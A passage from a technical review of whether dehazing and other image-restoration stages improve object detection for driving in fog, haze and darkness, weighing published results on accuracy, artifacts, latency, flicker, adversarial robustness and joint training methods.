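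These weaknesses don't justify using the specially trained DehazeFormer. In real fog, detection scored 1.7 points lower with it than with no processing, and that gap would have to disappear on a larger test set just for the two to be equal.

### Gains that grow with fog density

The case for dehazing is stronger in thick synthetic fog. *Improving Object Detection Performance by Preprocessing Dehazing with a DCP-Based Lightweight U-Net* (2026) tested a small dehazing network, DL-U-Net, as a preprocessing step for YOLO26n, a lightweight detector trained on ordinary photographs. On Foggy Cityscapes, mAP@0.5 rose by 0.39% at a visibility of 600 metres, 6.60% at 300 metres and 13.37% at 150 metres.

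These are relative gains. In the thickest fog, the score rose from about 0.19 to 0.215, still below the score of about 0.25 that the detector reached in the thinnest fog without dehazing. Most of the improvement came from detecting objects that had been missed before, with recall rising by 2.1 points and precision by 0.6. Boxes did not become much more accurate. When a match required an IoU of 0.75, dehazing made almost no difference or slightly lowered the score in the two thinner fogs, and added about half a point in the thickest.

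Of the two other networks in the same experiment, DehazeFormer improved detection at every fog density, while AOD-Net lowered the score by 2.4% in the thinnest fog and raised it in the thickest. This may be because most objects are still detectable in thin fog, so there is little to gain and the errors the network introduces matter more. One author runs a company, and a grant for commercialising image-denoising hardware paid for part of the work, but the paper reports modest gains and includes unfavourable results.

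*FogDrive* extends the comparison to much thicker fog, with 7,188 test frames at each density. Its YOLOv8-m detector, trained on clear frames from the same simulator, scored 0.692 on clear test frames. The table gives mAP@0.5.

| Input to the detector | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched fog | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| DehazeFormer, generic | 0.585 | 0.501 | 0.327 |
| DehazeFormer, fine-tuned on *FogDrive* | 0.609 | 0.559 | below 0.438 |
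| Dark channel prior | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
| Untouched fog, detector trained on it | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |

The dark channel prior raises the detection score by a relative 12% at 165 metres visibility, close to DL-U-Net's 13% at 150 metres, and by 61% at 50 metres. But the share of the lost score that the best dehazing method recovers falls as the fog thickens, from 50% at 165 metres to 43% at 100 and 40% at 50. The relative gain is still larger in thick fog because the detector's score is so low there that even a partial recovery is a large improvement.

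Even with dehazing, detectors trained on clear images never matched those trained on fog, and the gap widened as the fog thickened. At 50 metres visibility, the fog-trained detector found 59% of the vehicles, while the clear-trained one found 44% with the best dehazing method and 25% without dehazing.

*FogDrive* also shows that PSNR can be a poor guide to detection performance. After fine-tuning on the simulator's own fog, DehazeFormer had a PSNR 10 to 13 decibels higher than the dark channel prior, but detection was as good or better with the prior at every fog density. By SSIM, the prior's output was less similar to the clear image than the unrestored foggy image was. The prior may have helped detection because it raises contrast aggressively, which a detector can use even when the colours are wrong.

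Aryashad and colleagues found that the same prior lowered detection scores by more than two points in real fog. *FogDrive*'s simulated fog has uniform density and exactly follows the equation that the prior inverts, but real fog does not. The favourable result may therefore reflect how the fog was simulated more than how the prior would perform on the road.

### Thick fog is no guarantee

In *PhysDNet* (2026), two well-known dehazing networks made detection worse even when visibility was 50 metres. The experiment added synthetic fog to 426 real driving frames from a near-infrared camera and tested detection with YOLOv8-M, which had been trained on ordinary photographs.

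| Input to the detector | mAP (%) | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Clear frames | 14.33 | – |
| Untouched fog | 8.64 | – |
| AOD-Net | 7.02 | made worse |
| DehazeFormer-T | 7.92 | made worse |
| FFA-Net | 10.66 | 36% |
| DEA-Net | 11.10 | 43% |
| PhysDNet-L | 11.76 | 55% |

Unlike ordinary dehazing, PhysDNet-L uses lidar distances as well as the image. DEA-Net, which used only the image here, scored nearly as well. The score on clear frames was low because the detector had not trained on this kind of image.

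In one part of this experiment, a much better image score brought only slightly better detection. Removing the physical model from PhysDNet's training lowered its PSNR by 5.5 decibels and its mAP by one point. DehazeFormer-T had a PSNR above 32 decibels on the experiment's ordinary synthetic fog but still harmed detection in the denser fog. That density was outside PhysDNet's training range, which makes its detection gain there more impressive.

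### Evidence from drones and a claim of 13 points

In tests on drone images, the effect on detection also depended on the dehazing network. Bozkır and Özenç (2025), in *Not all fog removers are equal*, added three levels of haze to 548 aerial photographs and compared four dehazing networks in front of YOLOv8 and YOLOv10. gUNet helped detection the most, while Dehamer made it worse because of the artifacts it produced.

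HazyDet, a large collection of hazy drone images, includes both synthetic and real haze. A results table on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists scores for the detector Faster R-CNN with and without dehazing networks in front of it. Without dehazing, it reached a mAP of 39.5% in synthetic haze and 21.5% in real haze. C2PNet added 3.4 points in synthetic haze but only 0.9 in real haze, gUNet added 3.2 and 0.7, and DehazeFormer added 3.0 and 0.4. GridDehaze lowered both scores. The review *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) found that two networks with weak haze removal or unstable textures lowered the detector's score on HazyDet by 3 to 8 points.

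Drones look down on small objects from far away, so these numbers do not apply to cars. The drop from about 3 points to under 1 is still informative because the detector and the dehazing networks were the same in both kinds of haze. It also fits the driving results.

*ADAM-Dehaze* (AlHindaassi, Alam and Karray, 2025) claims the largest improvement in detection on real foggy images, up to 13 points of mAP. Its system estimates the fog density and sends each image to one of three dehazing networks, the largest for the thickest fog. The detailed results on RTTS, a collection of real hazy traffic images, support a much smaller improvement. ADAM-Dehaze reached 56%, and five other dehazing methods reached between 51% and 55%. The biggest gap for any single class was 10 points, for motorbikes.

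That comparison has no row for images that weren't dehazed, so it ranks dehazing methods without showing whether any of them helped. The researchers had also fine-tuned their detector, YOLOv8n, on synthetic fog. A detector trained this way might have done as well or better on the original hazy images, as one did in *FogDrive*. One extra run on those images would have shown whether it did.

### When a cascade is worth running

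A cascade makes the most sense when the detector was trained on few foggy images and the developer can't retrain it, for example because a supplier delivers it as a finished product. If the developer can retrain the detector, the experiments that tested both options favour using the bad-weather images for that instead.

The fog also has to be thick enough for the repair to outweigh the errors the restoration network introduces. AOD-Net's results on Foggy Cityscapes suggest switching restoration off in thin fog, and presumably in clear air, where there is nothing to repair. That requires a reliable measure of fog density. The density classifier in ADAM-Dehaze was right for 99.8% of 5,000 test images, but those images had synthetic fog at only three densities, corresponding to visibilities of about 100, 50 and 33 metres. Real fog varies continuously in density, and images of it rarely come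 with density labels.

Neither condition helps if the restoration network was trained on fog that differs from real fog. Before using such a network, a developer would need to run the intended detector on real foggy images from the vehicle's own camera, with and without restoration, and on enough images to measure a gain of less than a point. A good score in synthetic fog, a high PSNR or a pleasing picture cannot replace this test.

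The test should also score pedestrians and cyclists separately, because an average can hide their results. In *PhysDNet*'s experiment, the largest version of the network recovered 60% of the loss for vehicles and 50% for people. For cyclists, the detector's average precision was 1.05% on clear frames and 2.42% on foggy frames that had not been dehazed. These scores cannot show whether dehazing helps detect cyclists, because they are very low and are higher in fog than in clear conditions.

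## How a restoration stage introduces new errors

A restoration network changes every image it processes, including images in which the detector could already find objects. It can add false edges or blur the few pixels that make up a distant cyclist. Single-image scores can reveal this damage, but they don't measure the delay that restoration adds or flicker between frames.

### Artifacts and thin objects

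Artifacts are patterns that processing adds to an image. The dark channel prior can leave halos around objects, and contrast filters such as CLAHE amplify noise along with real edges. Neural networks often smooth away fine texture along with the noise. Detectors rely on edges and texture, so these changes can lower their confidence or shift their bounding boxes.

Smoothing reduces the contrast of thin objects most. A camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels records a 4-centimetre-wide bicycle tyre 30 metres away as a line 2 pixels wide. Smoothing over 5 pixels would cut that line's contrast by 60%. A 40-centimetre-wide motorcycle engine at the same distance spans 20 pixels and would keep its full contrast except near its edges.

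In *Investigating Weather-Adaptive Dehazing Effects on YOLOv9 Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, Saptoto, Andono and colleagues (2026) trained one YOLOv9 detector on unprocessed images from DAWN and another on processed ones. They used the dark channel prior for fog, and versions of CLAHE with colour correction for rain, snow and sandstorms. The table gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5 on about 100 test images.

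| Class | Untouched (%) | Processed (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 70.0 | 20.6 | −49.4 |
| Bus | 61.2 | 54.0 | −7.2 |
| Car | 91.7 | 88.6 | −3.1 |
| Truck | 55.4 | 52.6 | −2.8 |
| Person | 71.4 | 69.2 | −2.2 |
| Motorcycle | 66.5 | 69.8 | +3.3 |
| All classes (mAP) | 69.4 | 59.2 | −10.2 |

Saptoto and colleagues conclude that this processing damages thin structures and helps compact ones. But bicycles alone account for four-fifths of the fall in mAP, and the test images probably contained very few of them. The researchers put the number at about 60, of which the detector found two after processing. By Kenk and Hassaballah's percentages, however, all of DAWN contains only about 107 bicycles and motorcycles, so a tenth of its images should contain about 11. The researchers' breakdown of 179 missed objects includes no bicycles, which also suggests there were fewer than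 60. If the test images had only four bicycles, missing two more would lower recall by 50 points.

Image size may also have affected the results. The researchers resized the processed images to 416 by 416 pixels, although the detector takes 640 by 640 images. If they did not shrink the untouched images in the same way, the processed ones had lost fine detail before detection, which would hurt bicycle detection most.

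Overall precision rose by 5.6 points and recall by 7.6. Saptoto and colleagues infer that the detector found more objects but placed its boxes less accurately. That inference is doubtful, because a badly placed box normally counts as a false alarm and its object as missed, which would lower both scores. They trained each detector only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

The result for people is based on more objects. The detector missed 15 of the 51 people after processing, compared with 4 before. Average precision for people barely changed, so many of the extra misses may be people whose boxes scored just below the confidence threshold.

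Other evidence on thin objects is mixed. In *PhysDNet*'s test with synthetic fog, DEA-Net recovered 49% of the detection score lost to fog for vehicles but only 16% for people, who are narrower. DehazeFormer-T lowered the score for vehicles and slightly raised it for people.

### Dehazing clear images

A vehicle that dehazes every frame will mostly dehaze clear ones. Kumar and Chadha (2025), in *From Fog to Failure*, found that dehazing clear images can harm detection. In their pipeline, a small detector first marks regions that probably contain objects. AOD-NetX, a modified AOD-Net, then dehazes the image with extra weight on those regions, and a larger detector looks for objects in the dehazed image. If the small detector misses an object in the fog, that object gets no extra weight.

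They trained the dehazing networks on Foggy Cityscapes and left the detectors as they were. The table gives mAP in per cent.

| Pipeline | Clear images | Synthetic fog | Real haze (RTTS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x alone | 56.4 | 48.5 | 66.6 |
| AOD-Net, then YOLOv5x | 68.1 | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| Small detector, AOD-NetX, YOLOv5x | 49.0 | 61.5 | 53.0 |
| YOLOv8x alone | 52.4 | 49.5 | 69.8 |
| AOD-Net, then YOLOv8x | 61.0 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
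| Small detector, AOD-NetX, YOLOv8x | 51.5 | 61.1 | 53.1 |

On clear images, the full pipeline lost 7.5 points with YOLOv5x but only 0.9 with YOLOv8x. Kumar and Chadha suggest that AOD-NetX distorts clear images because it was trained on foggy ones. But plain AOD-Net was trained on the same data and raised the clear-weather score by 9 to 12 points. This gain is hard to explain because the images had no fog to remove.

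The pipeline lowered detection scores far more in real haze, by 14 points with YOLOv5x and 17 with YOLOv8x. These numbers warrant some caution because the paper also reports PSNR scores for RTTS, which lacks the clear reference images needed to calculate them.

### Switching restoration on only when needed

Kumar and Chadha propose estimating the haze first and dehazing the image only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Kang, Garg and Bharadwaj (2026), in *Input-Adaptive Gating of a Dehazing Front-End*, tested such a switch in a system that outlines walls and doorways in smoke for firefighters. The switch averages the dark channel over the image and runs the dehazing network only if the average exceeds 0.585.

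They added synthetic haze to 50 photographs and scored the outlines with the F-measure, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect result.

| Policy | Clear | t = 0.7 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.35 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never dehaze | 0.738 | 0.720 | 0.623 | 0.438 | 0.630 |
| Always dehaze | 0.710 | 0.686 | 0.662 | 0.598 | 0.664 |
| Switch | 0.736 | 0.717 | 0.648 | 0.598 | 0.675 |
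| Share of images the switch dehazed | 2% | 14% | 72% | 100% | – |

(The published table has 0.716 for the switch on clear images, but the paper's text and its average both imply about 0.736.)

Dehazing made results worse in clear air and light haze, where the network smoothed away more detail than the haze had hidden. The switch avoided nearly all of that loss and kept the full gain in the densest haze. It did worst at t = 0.5, where it left 28% of the images hazy and scored 0.014 lower than dehazing every image.

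Failing to dehaze in the densest haze lowers the score by 0.160, while dehazing a clear image lowers it by 0.028. This favours a low threshold for dehazing, but a car drives in clear air far more often than in dense fog. If those were the only two conditions, dehazing every frame would score better than dehazing none only if dense fog made up more than 15% of the frames.

The dark channel can also indicate the wrong weather. A snow-covered street has few dark pixels, so it could trigger dehazing in clear air, while fog at night may be too dim to trigger it. Kang and colleagues fitted their threshold to uniform synthetic haze and say that it needs refitting for real fires. A version for roads would also need refitting, with a detector's score in place of the outline score.

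### Delay

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. If firm braking on a dry road would have stopped it just short of a pedestrian, starting to brake 3 metres later means it hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h.

Small networks can be much faster than that, even on chips suited to a car. PhysDNet's three versions process 99, 45 and 29 frames per second on a chip that draws less than 4 watts. Such chips support only certain operations, which don't include the attention used in transformers such as DehazeFormer. Of the other dehazing networks in the comparison, only AOD-Net could run on the chip, and it restored images poorly.

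Diffusion models vary widely in speed. *Dynamic Time Step Prediction in Inverse Heat Dissipation for Blur-Like Image Restoration* (2026) reports times of 0.72 to 8.9 seconds per image for four methods on an A100, a data-centre processor. *AdaQual-Diff* (2025) uses two diffusion steps and takes 17 milliseconds on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), which puts a diffusion model inside a driving detector, cuts the number of steps from 1,000 to 10 to save time.

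| Method | Hardware | Image size (pixels) | Time per image | Travel at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysDNet-S | Chip under 4 W | 256 × 256 | 10 ms | 0.3 m |
| PhysDNet-L | Chip under 4 W | 256 × 256 | 34 ms | 1.0 m |
| Kang and colleagues' network | Raspberry Pi 4 | 256 × 256 | 470 ms | 14 m |
| AdaQual-Diff | RTX 3090 | – | 17 ms | 0.5 m |
| Four diffusion methods | A100 | 512 × 512 | 0.72–8.9 s | 22–267 m |

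The desktop and data-centre cards draw hundreds of watts, so these diffusion times would be longer on a low-power chip. The network in *Clear Nights Ahead* (2025), which handles mixed weather at night, is faster than most diffusion models but still takes 0.32 seconds, during which the car travels nearly 10 metres.

The fast networks were timed on small images. At the same rate per pixel, PhysDNet-S would need a third of a second for a full driving frame, which has 32 times as many pixels, and PhysDNet-L would need more than a second. Shrinking the frame avoids this delay but discards detail. The pedestrian who was 5 pixels wide at 50 metres in *FogDrive*'s camera would be one pixel wide if the frame were shrunk from 1,280 pixels across to 256.

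A system with a high frame rate can still have a long delay. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) describes a fruit-counting system that processes more than 30 frames per second on a small embedded computer, yet each frame takes 121 to 156 milliseconds to pass from the video decoder through the tracker. The system can sustain that frame rate because its stages work on different frames at the same time. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 4.7 metres in 156 milliseconds. The times for PhysDNet in the table are calculated from its frame rates, so the true delay could be longer.

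If the delay is known and constant, a tracker can partly compensate by predicting where a moving object is now, but it cannot do this for a pedestrian it has not yet detected. A switch also makes the delay vary. Kang and colleagues' system takes about 110 milliseconds per frame in clear air and 570 in dense haze. Those times are for a compressed version of their network, while the scores in the earlier table are for the more accurate full version.

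### Flicker

Most restoration networks process each frame separately, so their output can change between frames even when the scene barely changes. The dark coat in the dehazing example has a recorded brightness of 190. With an estimated airlight of 220, the dark channel prior restores it to 95. If a bright patch of sky leaves the view and the estimate drops to 210 in the next frame, the coat's restored brightness rises to 112. Diffusion models can also generate different details in successive frames, so a hallucinated object may appear and vanish.

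These changes can push a detector's confidence above and below its threshold. Many trackers start to follow an object only after several detections in a row. Suppose a tracker needs three, and the detector's recall is 60%. If the detector finds the same six of ten pedestrians in every frame, the tracker confirms only those six, within 3 frames. If it instead finds each of the ten in a random 60% of frames, the tracker eventually confirms them all, but takes about 9 frames per pedestrian on average. At 30 frames per second, 9 frames last 0.3 seconds, in which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 9 metres. Recall is the same in both cases, so single-frame scores do not show this difference.

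Flicker can also move the boxes. With the 1,500-pixel camera, a 2-pixel sideways shift at 30 metres corresponds to 4 centimetres. Over one frame, that is an apparent speed of 1.2 metres per second, so a pedestrian waiting at the kerb could seem to have started walking. Trackers smooth out such jumps, but more smoothing makes them slower to detect a pedestrian who actually steps out.

Methods that estimate airlight would flicker less if they averaged the estimate over several frames. Switching restoration on and off can also cause flicker when the haze level fluctuates around the threshold, and a lower threshold for switching off than for switching on would reduce this. How much flicker matters on the road is uncertain, since most detection tests of restoration use separate images.

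### Deliberate attacks

Someone with a copy of a restoration network can calculate how its output responds to each input pixel, then choose tiny changes that together spoil the result. In *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing*, Vasilescu, Neacșu and Faur (2025) changed each pixel value by at most one brightness level out of 255. The PSNR of the dehazing network DehazeFormer-T fell from 33.7 decibels to 16.3, so the typical error grew from 5 levels to 39. Random noise of about 2.6 levels lowered the PSNR only to 33.0.

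Dehazing itself magnifies small changes in the input, tenfold at a transmission of 0.1, but a one-level change that causes a 39-level error is magnified far more than that. The error reflects how steeply the network's output can change with its input (its Lipschitz constant).

Gui, Cong and colleagues (2023) attacked six dehazing networks in *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient*. On Foggy Cityscapes, changing pixels by up to two intensity levels lowered PSNR by 15 to 20 decibels and worsened segmentation of the dehazed images. The attack did not need the clear image; it could instead push the output away from the network's normal result. On O-HAZE, a set of real photographs with machine-made haze, the same attack lowered PSNR by only 0.3 to 7.5 decibels, but the networks had scored much lower there even before the attack.

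Deraining networks are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Yang et al., 2022) tested six of them on street scenes with synthetic rain, using attacks that changed pixel values by one to eight levels. Segmentation suffered more than pedestrian detection. Averaged over the attack strengths, mean IoU was between 12% and 39%, while average precision for pedestrians was between 61% and 72%. In one example, an attack aimed at a single cyclist made the segmentation network label the rider as ground. Another attack spoiled the segmentation even though the derained image still looked good to a person.

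The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked images. Yu and colleagues combined it with changes to the network's design and raised mean IoU under attack to 76%, from 39% for the most robust of the six networks. Pedestrian detection rose only from 72% to 75%, and SSIM on unattacked images fell from 0.98 to 0.94.

Vasilescu and colleagues added small trainable layers to DehazeFormer-T and trained them on attacked images. This raised the network's PSNR under the one-level attack from 16.3 to 26.5 decibels but lowered it by 2.2 decibels on normal images. Under the four-level attack, the improved network still reached only 19.4 decibels. Gui and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

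All three papers altered digital images, and none shows an attack on a vehicle. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a set of test scenarios for self-driving software, notes that pixel-by-pixel changes are not feasible as physical attacks. Physical attacks use printed patches or camouflage, which must keep working as the distance, angle and light change. An attacker who could alter the camera's data inside the car would have simpler ways to hide a pedestrian.

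## Training the detector for bad conditions, with or without restoration

A developer who can retrain the detector can train it directly to handle fog or darkness. This usually means adding labelled bad-weather images to the training set, but domain adaptation can use unlabelled ones. Restoration can still be used, either as a separate network trained to reduce the detector's errors or as an extra task inside the detector.

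### Real and synthetic weather in the training set

Synthetic weather saves labelling work because the boxes drawn on the clear photograph still apply. Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues compared it with real weather and with restoration in *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions* (2024). They trained YOLOv5 detectors on BDD100K to find people and vehicles, and tested them on the real bad-weather images in DAWN. They made the synthetic weather using formulas, CycleGAN and style transfer, which repaints one photograph in the colours and textures of another. The table gives mAP in per cent.

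| Training images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bad weather added | 51.9 | 50.6 | 48.7 | 50.4 |
| Real bad weather added | 52.3 | 47.4 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Weather from formulas added | 51.5 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| CycleGAN weather added | 50.8 | 49.5 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| Style-transfer weather added | 52.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.0 |

Training with real weather gave the best scores in fog and snow, but it lowered the score in rain by 3.2 points, which left its average just below that of the detector trained with no added weather. Gupta and colleagues conclude that real weather works best, but the five averages span only 1.3 points, too little to rank the methods on a test set of 1,000 images. Ordinary augmentation (random colour changes, blur and blended pairs of images) had a larger effect, raising the average of the detector without added weather from 48.5% to 50.4%.

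The effect may have been small because the researchers added only about 1,000 synthetic images per weather type to a training set of tens of thousands. *UniDet-D* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger share of synthetic images. Its YOLOX detector gained 4 to 8 points in synthetic rain, fog and snow but fell from 79.1% to 75.8% in clear weather.

Restoring images worked less well than training the detector on any of the training sets. Gupta and colleagues applied 17 restoration methods to images before passing them to a detector trained without bad-weather images, and 15 of the methods lowered its score. The other two raised it by 0.2 and 0.5 points. One deraining network increased precision from 76% to 87% but cut recall from 74% to 61%, which is a poor tradeoff for driving.

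### Domain adaptation

Labelling foggy images takes time, and annotators overlook faint objects. Domain adaptation combines labelled clear images with unlabelled foggy ones. A common version adds a small classifier that reads the detector's internal features and guesses whether the image was clear or foggy. The detector learns to find objects in the clear images while making the classifier guess wrong:

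L = L_det(clear images) − λ L_guess(clear and foggy images).

L_guess is the classifier's error and λ sets its weight. If the classifier can do no better than chance, the features no longer reveal the weather, and the layers that draw the boxes should work on both kinds of image. Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN, from 2018, applies one such classifier to the whole image and another to each candidate object.

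This matches the two sets of images only as groups. If the clear images come from a city centre and the foggy ones from country roads, their features also differ because the foggy set contains fewer people. Training that removes this difference could make it harder for the detector to tell people from empty road.

Other methods train the detector further on foggy images, using its own confident boxes as labels. But detectors in fog mostly fail by missing objects. A missed pedestrian has no box and counts as background, so further training teaches the detector to ignore that pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues add that domain adaptation often depends on diverse training images, and Fang and colleagues note that the adapted detectors often suit only particular conditions.

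### Restorers that learn from the detector

A restoration network normally learns to match clear images, but it can learn from the detector's mistakes instead. During training, a program can calculate how a small change in each restored pixel would alter the detection loss, then adjust the restorer's weights to reduce that loss. In 2017, researchers joined AOD-Net, the small dehazing network described earlier, to the detector Faster R-CNN and trained the two together in this way. The detector also learned from hazy images, so any improvement could have come from either network.

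IA-YOLO restricts the restorer to a handful of photo-editing filters. A small network examines a shrunken copy of the image and chooses settings for white balance, gamma, tone, contrast, sharpening and dehazing. The dehazing filter is the dark channel prior with an adjustable strength ω:

t = 1 − ωD.

For the example pixel with value 190 and D = 0.8, lowering ω from the standard 0.95 to 0.5 raises the restored value from 95 to 170. The network learns which strength to use from the detection loss alone, so the restored image need not look natural.

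GDIP runs the filters in parallel and gives each a weight between 0 and 1, so it can switch off the ones that don't help. FeatEnHancer replaces the named filters with learned features at several scales.

IA-YOLO's filters have so few settings that they are unlikely to add a cyclist who isn't there. But it applies the same settings to the whole image, so it handles an unevenly lit street no better than a single brightening curve does. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to fixed-parameter filters in general.

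### One loss with two goals

Restoration can also share layers with the detector. The early layers turn the image into features, one branch uses them to draw boxes, and another uses them to rebuild the clear image. Both branches train together on

L = L_det + λ L_res,

where L_res is the difference between the rebuilt image and the clear original.

The two goals can conflict because they weight pixels differently. A pedestrian 5 pixels wide and 18 tall covers 0.02% of a 640 by 640 image, so erasing that pedestrian barely changes L_res, whereas a slightly wrong sky colour changes it a lot. For detection, the erased pedestrian matters much more than the sky colour.

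The conflict also shows up in the arithmetic of training. Let g_d and g_r be the gradients of the two losses, the directions in which changing the shared weights raises each loss fastest. A small training step of size μ changes the detection loss by about

−μ (‖g_d‖² + λ g_d · g_r).

If the two goals are compatible, g_d · g_r is positive and restoration speeds up the learning of detection. Suppose instead that ‖g_d‖² is 1, g_d · g_r is −0.2 and λ is 10. The bracket is then 1 − 2 = −1, so the step makes detection worse. Lowering λ to 2 would raise the bracket to 0.6, but it would also reduce restoration's influence on the features.

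### LR-YOLO and its rivals

In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues compared most of these approaches and introduced a shared-layer design, LR-YOLO. They made training images by adding haze to ordinary photographs or darkening them with gamma correction. The real test images came from RTTS and ExDark. The table gives mAP@0.5 in per cent for systems built on YOLOv8.

| System | Synthetic haze | Real haze | Synthetic darkness | Real darkness |
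|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, apparently trained on clear images | 54.3 | 45.3 | 63.4 | 50.0 |
| Detector trained on haze or darkness | – | 49.3 | – | 51.6 |
| ConvIR dehazing, then detector | 80.5 | 49.3 | – | – |
| LLFormer brightening, then detector | – | – | 66.2 | 46.6 |
| Retinexformer brightening, then detector | – | – | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| IA-YOLO's filters | 80.6 | 47.7 | 66.5 | 49.6 |
| GDIP | 81.0 | 50.3 | 68.9 | 51.2 |
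| FeatEnHancer | 81.2 | 48.4 | 68.7 | 51.8 |
| LR-YOLO | 83.3 | 53.2 | 71.7 | 54.5 |

Dehazing with ConvIR raised the score by 26 points on synthetic haze and by 4 on real haze. Training the detector on synthetic haze without restoration also added 4 points on real haze, bringing the score to 49.3%. YOLOv10 showed a similar result, scoring 46.1% with ConvIR and 46.0% with haze training alone. The paper's tests of LR-YOLO's parts confirm that the detector scoring 49.3% was trained on hazy images. A caption implies that the detector in the table's first row was too, but its score of 54.3% on synthetic haze makes that unlikely.

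In real darkness, both brightening networks made detection worse. Average precision for people fell from 55.5% on the unprocessed images to 50.7% with LLFormer and 51.3% with Retinexformer. These networks had learned to undo gamma correction, which doesn't reproduce the noise of a real night image.

Tuning the restorer for the detector helped only slightly. Training ConvIR and the detector alternately raised the detection score in real haze from 49.3% to 50.1%. The same training raised the score with Retinexformer to 49.5% in real darkness, still below the score on unrestored images. Among the filter methods, only GDIP clearly beat a detector trained on haze, and none clearly beat one trained on darkness.

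LR-YOLO was the only method well ahead of plain training, by 3.9 points in real haze and 2.9 in real darkness. It takes features from the first three stages of the detector and adds a small branch that rebuilds the clear image. Its full loss has a third term:

L = L_det + 10 L_res + 0.01 ‖∇θ f(x)‖.

This term penalises outputs that change sharply when the network's weights θ change. On real haze, the restoration loss alone raised the score from 49.3% to 51.3%, and the third term alone raised it to 50.1%.

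In real haze, most of LR-YOLO's advantage over ConvIR came from motorbikes (8.4 points) and buses (5.8 points). The advantage was 1.3 points for bicycles and only 0.7 for people. The advantage over a haze-trained detector was also smaller with other detectors, at 1.4 points for RT-DETR and 2.7 for Faster R-CNN.

The experiments also show that restoration and detection can conflict. LR-YOLO reached a PSNR of 23.7 decibels on synthetic haze when trained only for restoration, and 22.7 when trained for detection as well. Sharing two or four stages between the tasks instead of three lowered detection scores by 0.4 to 1.3 points, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss with four stages to interference. In an extreme case, IA-YOLO's filters greatly improved detection on synthetic haze, but their output had a PSNR of 13.1 decibels, slightly lower than the 13.5 of the unprocessed hazy image.

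### Does sensitivity explain why cascades fail?

Zhao and colleagues argue that cascades fail because detectors react too strongly to small changes. They measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the smallest C for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ C ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If C is 3, changing the image by one unit changes the output by at most three. To estimate it, they calculated the norm of the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input pixel. For the restoration network ConvIR the norm was between 1 and 3.5, and for the detector it was nearly ten times larger.

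In a cascade, these limits multiply, so with constants of 3 and 30, a one-unit change in the haze could move the final output by up to 90 units. Zhao and colleagues found that a slight change in haze density shifted nearly half of the detector's features in a cascade. In one of their examples, the cascade detected a car at one haze density and missed it at another. They argue that LR-YOLO works because restoration is a smooth task that makes the shared layers less sensitive.

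The instability looks real, but comparing Jacobian norms does not establish its cause, because a restoration network outputs pixel values while a detector outputs features, class scores and box positions. Expressing a box position in pixels instead of as a fraction of a 640-pixel image multiplies that part of the Jacobian by 640 without changing the detector's behavior.

A useful detector also has to be sensitive, because a small patch of pixels can be the only difference between an empty road and one with a pedestrian. A low Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't make a detector useful, since a network that never draws a box has a constant of zero. The constant reflects the detector's maximum response to any possible change in the image, but the relevant measure is its response to the errors that restoration introduces.

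The paper's mathematical argument assumes much of what it needs to show. Its bound on how the Lipschitz constant of the shared layers changes during training is

d(Lip)/dt ≤ −λγ + ξ(t).

Here ξ(t) is the effect of the detection loss, and γ measures how much reducing the restoration loss also reduces sensitivity. γ is assumed to be positive, but sensitivity can still rise if ξ(t) is larger than λγ.

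Other methods of reducing sensitivity give the theory mixed support. Spectral norm regularisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input, raised the score on real haze by only 0.8 points. Adversarial training, the defence against attacks described earlier, lowered the score from 49.3% to 40.8%. This may be because adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images, but the result shows that resisting small changes is not enough to raise the score.

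Zhao and colleagues measured a lower Jacobian norm in LR-YOLO during training, so reduced sensitivity may contribute. The restoration loss also gives the detector a clear version of every training image, which a haze-trained baseline lacks. A fair test would give the baseline the same clear images without restoration.

### Learning from a clear-image teacher

In October 2026, Pham reported an experiment close to that test. A teacher detector was given clear BDD100K images, and a student was given the same images with added noise. The student learned to find objects and to match the teacher's internal features, without restoring any pixels. On new noisy images, it scored 19.4% mAP, compared with 18.1% for a detector trained on noisy images alone. On ACDC's real bad-weather and night images, which neither had trained on, the student scored 13.6% and the other detector 11.7%.

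Clear images can therefore help a detector even when it does not reconstruct any images, although Pham gives no error range for these two comparisons. With RT-DETR, the gain on noisy images was 1.6 points, and the error range included zero. The training images also had noise instead of weather, so it is unclear how well the method would work if trained on fog.

Despite the average gain, the student missed 976 of the 8,091 objects that the detector without a teacher had found, with each noise level counted separately. Pham then took the part of that detector's features that did not point in the same direction as the teacher's features and added it to the student's. This recovered 129 of the 976 lost objects, while random changes of the same size recovered 42. The noisy images still contained useful information, and imitating the teacher had suppressed some of it. Several attempts to use this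 finding in training did not reliably improve on the simple method.

### Detectors without an enhancer

Two detectors published in 2026 use no image restoration. *FR-DETR* (Nguyen and Le, 2026) modifies the features inside RT-DETR, an attention-based detector. One module separates gradual changes across the features from fine edges and reweights both. Another strengthens the features around the detector's rough early boxes before the next stage. A pedestrian without an early box would benefit little from the second module.

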